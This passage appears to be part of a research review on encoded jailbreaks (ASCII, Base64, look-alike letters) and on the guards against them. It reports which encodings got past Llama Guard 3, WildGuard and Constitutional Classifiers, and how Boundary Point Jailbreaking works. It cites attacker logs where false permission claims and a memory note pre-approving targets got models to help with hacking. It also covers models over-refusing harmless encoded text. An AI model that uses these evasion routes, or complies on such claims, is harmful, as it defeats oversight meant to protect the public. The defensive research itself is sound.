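| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 0.81 → 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 0.79 → 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 0.37 → 0.28 |

A test that used only harmful requests would put all four models between 91% and 99% and rank Llama first. Yet Llama refused harmless requests just as often. It wasn't failing to read them, because all four models could decode between 88% and 98% of the look-alike text in a separate check, and did about equally well on harmful and harmless requests. Llama could read the requests and rejected them all regardless of content. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests but still answered most of the harmless ones, which is much closer to what a developer would want. (Mistral's small drop in harm gap could be chance.)

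### The wording of the prompt

An encoded prompt differs from a plain one in its characters and in the sentence announcing the encoding. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a control that kept the announcement but left the request in ordinary letters. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests in this form, up from 10%. The announcement alone reduced Llama's harm gap from 0.83 to 0.16, and the look-alike letters closed the rest of the gap.

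The announcement lowered Qwen's harm gap only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80, and the letters then lowered it to 0.55. For Tülu, most of the drop came from the announcement. The Qwen figures come from a separate run, so they differ a little from those in the table.

CipherChat's SelfCipher had shown the opposite effect. GPT-4 followed harmful examples far more often when the prompt described plain English as a cipher. Merely mentioning a code can therefore make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model and the rest of the prompt. This is also a problem for SORRY-Bench's comparison, which did not test unencoded text inside CipherChat's prompt.

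### The effect of further training

Tülu 3 is useful for studying safety training because its developers released versions from three stages of training. They first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally rewarded it for solving tasks with checkable answers. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with look-alike letters.

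The later training helped about as much in look-alike letters as in plain text, mainly by reducing needless refusals. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% in look-alikes. This is better generalization than the mismatch hypothesis might suggest, but the shortfall in look-alikes was still 0.34 at the last stage, compared with 0.35 at the first. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement. Refusals of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight loss of safety but could be chance.

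### An alphabet that lowered refusals

Zhang and colleagues also tested Unicode's mathematical bold letters. Llama, Qwen and Tülu decoded them perfectly. Mistral could not decode them at all and "refused" every request, harmful or harmless, which again shows that a failure to decode can look like caution.

Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests in bold letters, compared with 95% in plain text, and Llama refused 59% instead of 92%. Qwen's refusal rate was higher, at 86%. Tülu's result is the strongest sign of mismatched generalization in these experiments, because the model could read the text and refused only 6% of harmless requests, and the prompt contained no unsafe demonstrations. The answers it gave to harmful requests were not necessarily harmful. Zhang and colleagues report only refusals, because the judge they had used to detect successful jailbreaks also flagged 61% to 70%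 of replies to harmless plain requests.

Llama could read both Cyrillic look-alikes and bold letters, but the look-alikes made it refuse everything while bold letters made it refuse less. Results for one encoding may therefore not apply to another.

Harmless controls also affect the interpretation of some older ASCII results. Zhang and colleagues list CipherChat among the studies with no harmless comparison, which overlooks its test of ordinary instructions. GPT-4 succeeded on that test, which shows that it would follow ordinary instructions in the code, so confusion can't explain its unsafe replies. But Claude 2 did not take the test, and its lack of unsafe replies to the ASCII crime queries could come from recognizing harmful requests or from refusing nearly everything written in numbers. The low scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are ambiguous in the same way, since Latif and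 colleagues did not send harmless requests in code either.

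## Tests of defences and records of real misuse

Many developers supplement a model's own refusals with a content guard, a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard must be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. The researchers expected this problem to grow because more capable models may find subtler ways to hide meaning, and they doubted that human reviewers could keep up without help.

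A filter that can't decode a message may still detect that it is encoded and block it for that reason, but it will then block harmless encoded messages too.

### Content guards on encoded prompts

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and rewrote each in 19 ways. They put a short sentence before each encoded prompt to name the encoding, but didn't ask the guard to decode the prompt. The table shows, for some of these forms, how many of the 100 harmful prompts each guard blocked.

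| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 99 |
| Decimal ASCII | 0 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 0 | 0 |
| Unicode escapes (written-out code points) | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible zero-width characters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |

Both guards caught nearly every prompt in plain English and none in the numeric codes. The 95% interval for zero out of 100 extends to about 4%, so chance can't explain the difference. Across the 12 ciphers, the only prompts that either guard blocked were two in ROT13. These results fit Wei and colleagues' argument well and show that neither guard blocked prompts just because they were encoded.

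The guards were less consistent when the text still looked like letters. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 harmful prompts in full-width letters, the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, and WildGuard blocked none. Look-alike letters also changed the number of false alarms. Llama Guard 3 blocked 39 of the 100 harmless prompts, up from 23 in plain English, while WildGuard blocked 23, down from 45.

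A zero in this table doesn't mean that an attack would succeed, since the chat model may not be able to read the code either. The risk arises when a small guard model screens prompts for a much stronger model, and GPT-4 could already read ASCII in 2023. The test also covered only prompts. A filter on replies could still catch an attack that the prompt filter missed, especially if the model answers in plain English. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), in which Xin and colleagues filtered both prompts and replies and found that nearly every jailbreak they tried was caught by at least one filter.

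### Whether the guards could read the codes

A guard may pass an encoded request because it failed to decode the harmful content, or it may decode the content and still answer "safe". Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure. More training on verdicts can fix a policy failure, but it can't help a guard that is unable to decode the request.

To tell the two apart, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless plain-English prompts using only a guard's internal activity. They then applied the same probe to the guard's activity on encoded versions of the prompts. If the probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, the content had presumably survived the encoding.

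In a standard significance test, 17 of the 19 encodings passed for Llama Guard 3 and 12 passed for WildGuard, but most of these results were spurious. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Encoding preserves such a difference, so the probe could do well just by picking up length. The model underlying Llama Guard 3 couldn't decode one Caesar cipher at all, yet the guard appeared to recognize 77% of the harmful prompts in that cipher while blocking none. If the recognition had been real, this would have been a serious policy failure.

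The researchers then controlled for length, required the probe to do better than it did on codes the underlying model couldn't read, and tested it on prompts it had not seen in training. Only three encodings passed these checks for Llama Guard 3 and four for WildGuard, and none of them was a numeric code.

They therefore list the numeric codes as "unmeasured" rather than "never decoded". Their probe reads one selected place in the network and finds only information that the guard stores there in a simple form. A guard might hold the decoded request in some other form or place. The zeros for ASCII, hexadecimal and Unicode are therefore reliable, but their cause is unknown. The clearest policy failure came with zero-width characters, where about 8 of 100 harmful prompts got past Llama Guard 3, and 7 got past WildGuard, even though the probe could recover their harmful content.

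### Training models to reason before they refuse

One remedy is to extend the chat model's own safety training to encoded requests. Developers can add examples in each code, but there are many codes. They can also train the model to think before answering, in the hope that it will decode the request and recognize the harm in any notation. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), an early version of this approach, trained models to reason about written safety rules before replying. *Recoverable but Unused* gives some reason to think this could work, since decoding the request first restored refusals.

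In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Overall, three complied more and GPT-OSS-20B refused more.

The decision whether to refuse also seemed to come early. A probe could predict refusal with 76% to 88% accuracy from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the rest still contained arguments for and against complying.

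Ri and colleagues also tried six training methods meant to improve safety in reasoning models. Most reduced one kind of error but increased another. ThinkSafe, for example, cut the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 87% to 31%, but raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 6% to 45%.

Encoded requests, which Ri and colleagues did not set out to study, may be an exception. A model can assess a plain English request early, but it can hardly assess a string of numbers before decoding it. Reasoning might therefore matter more for ASCII requests than it did in these tests. Checking this would require the same comparison on encoded requests, both harmful and harmless.

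### Decoding before classifying

Another remedy uses an ordinary program to decode prompts. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system with Transurban, a toll-road operator that wanted a guard for customer-service chatbots. The program first checks whether a prompt is in Base64 and decodes it if so. Otherwise it checks for Zulu and translates it into English. If the prompt is in neither, the program tries every Caesar shift and looks for one that produces English. Llama Guard 3, which the researchers also fine-tuned on examples of jailbreaks, then classifies the result.

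A test of the system used 1,879 harmful prompts, each rewritten with ten jailbreaks. The share of Base64 prompts blocked rose from 3% with the original guard to 99% with the system. For the Caesar cipher it rose from 5% to 85%, and for Zulu from 33% to 76%.

Decoding can't account for all of the improvement. The original guard blocked only 82% of the same prompts in plain English, so even a perfect decoder should have brought it to about 82% on Base64. The rest must come from fine-tuning, which turned out to be the more powerful of the two across all ten jailbreaks:

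| Version of the guard | Jailbreak prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Original Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% |
| With decoding only | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning only | 92.3% |
| With both | 94.1% |

The fine-tuned guard must have blocked many encoded prompts without a decoder. Its overall block rate was 92.3%, so even if it caught every prompt in the other seven jailbreaks, it blocked at least 74% of those in Base64, Caesar cipher and Zulu. The original guard blocked an average of 13% across these three.

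The guard may have learned to block anything that looks like Base64 rather than to read it, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it only on jailbreak prompts, all labelled unsafe. The test could not detect this, because all 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain English. False alarms on these prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%, which is still low, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate might be higher for harmless encoded or foreign-language text. The same harmful requests appeared in both the training and test data under different jailbreaks, which probably makes the fine-tuned versions look better than they are.

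Decoding, unlike fine-tuning, lets the guard treat a harmless encoded message like the same message typed normally, because a program turns it back into plain English before the guard checks it. The reported scores imply that decoding alone left the false-alarm rate on plain English at about 0.1%.

A decoder handles only the formats its designers anticipated. DecipherGuard has no rule for ASCII numbers, hexadecimal or Unicode code points. Such rules would be easy to add, but the tests don't show how well a decoder would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

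### Reading the prompt and reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks.

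They also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. This gets around the parity argument because the classifier can reject a coded exchange without understanding it. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons, compared with 14% without the classifiers. On ordinary traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

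Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in this design. The second classifier checked only the reply, so testers could tell the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The reply then looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the reply alongside the prompt.

Reading the prompt and reply together matters less for character codes than for private codes like these. Anyone can decode a reply in ASCII without seeing the prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about Base64. Joint reading should help more when an attacker scatters pieces of a request through a long prompt, because the pieces look harmless until the model starts putting them together in its reply.

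The final system uses two stages to reduce computation. A probe reads the protected model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If the protected model has decoded a request, the probe may be able to detect that, which could address the demand for parity without a second model of equal ability.

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, testers made some 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The earlier design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement is plausible but could be partly luck. The new system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed 3.5% as much computing as the earlier classifiers.

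Such averages are a poor measure of how often classifiers block harmless encoded text. If only one message in 10,000 were encoded, a classifier could block every one of them and raise the overall rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Those affected would include programmers and students with ordinary questions about ASCII or hexadecimal data, at least if the topic also looked like dangerous science.

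Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. They applied each to 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and measured the share of exchanges the classifier let through. The share was near zero for most jailbreaks. One exception was Fibonacci Encoding, which disguises ASCII codes as other numbers. The classifier let through 52% to 92% of exchanges that used it, but the encoding also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by about a third.

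The paper gives no separate figure for the plain decimal ASCII scheme, which it credits to CipherChat. It doesn't list the scheme among the exceptions, so the rate was probably near zero. With only 25 prompts per model, even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. Even when a prompt gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse to answer.

Haiku 4.5 could not decode the ASCII scheme when Zhu and colleagues gave it graduate-level science questions. If the deployed classifier is also built from Haiku 4.5, it would be stopping the same scheme on much stronger models, which is some evidence against a strict version of safety-capability parity. The classifier might recognize the coded format or the instructions around it, or training might have taught it to read the code.

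The strongest attack in the test, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses an automated search to find strings of text that make the classifier pass whatever follows, so the question doesn't need to be encoded. Between 92% and 100% of its exchanges got through, and the strongest model lost only about 2% of its accuracy. An attacker with the resources for such a search would have little reason to use ASCII.

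### What attackers' logs show

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) analyses prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and vulnerability research. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the user's machine. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

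The Talos researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Usually a user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Many said they owned the equipment, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some split a risky job into harmless-looking parts. One saved a note in the model's permanent memory declaring all targets approved in advance, so the claim carried over to every later session.

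Models sometimes resisted. One user asked for help with tools for overwhelming websites with traffic, claiming they were for testing a home network. The model objected as this explanation became less believable, but it had already written the basic tools. After one model refused another user's request, that user switched to an uncensored model and completed the task.

These records fit the SORRY-Bench results, in which GPT-4o complied far more often with persuasive requests in plain English than with requests in ASCII. People have little reason to encode a request if a false claim of ownership is enough. The records are therefore better evidence of what attackers needed than of whether encoding would have worked.

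The logs are also a skewed sample, because they come from people careless enough to leave their files exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Cisco Talos collected them from machines running particular programs, mostly coding tools, which would miss conversations on ordinary chat websites. Some of the recovered material was incomplete, and for one operation the researchers had instruction files and results but no conversations. Talos also gives no total number of logs or users, and the word "sophisticated" does not make clear whether anyone tried something as simple as Base64.

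The cases of real misuse involve computer crime and spam, while Anthropic's classifiers guard against help with weapons of mass destruction. Encoding is much more common among people trying to defeat those classifiers than in the misuse cases. Of the 19 ciphers that Zhu and colleagues collected, 11, including one based on hexadecimal, came from Anthropic's bug bounty program. Those submissions show what skilled people try against a strong filter, but they don't measure how often criminals use codes.
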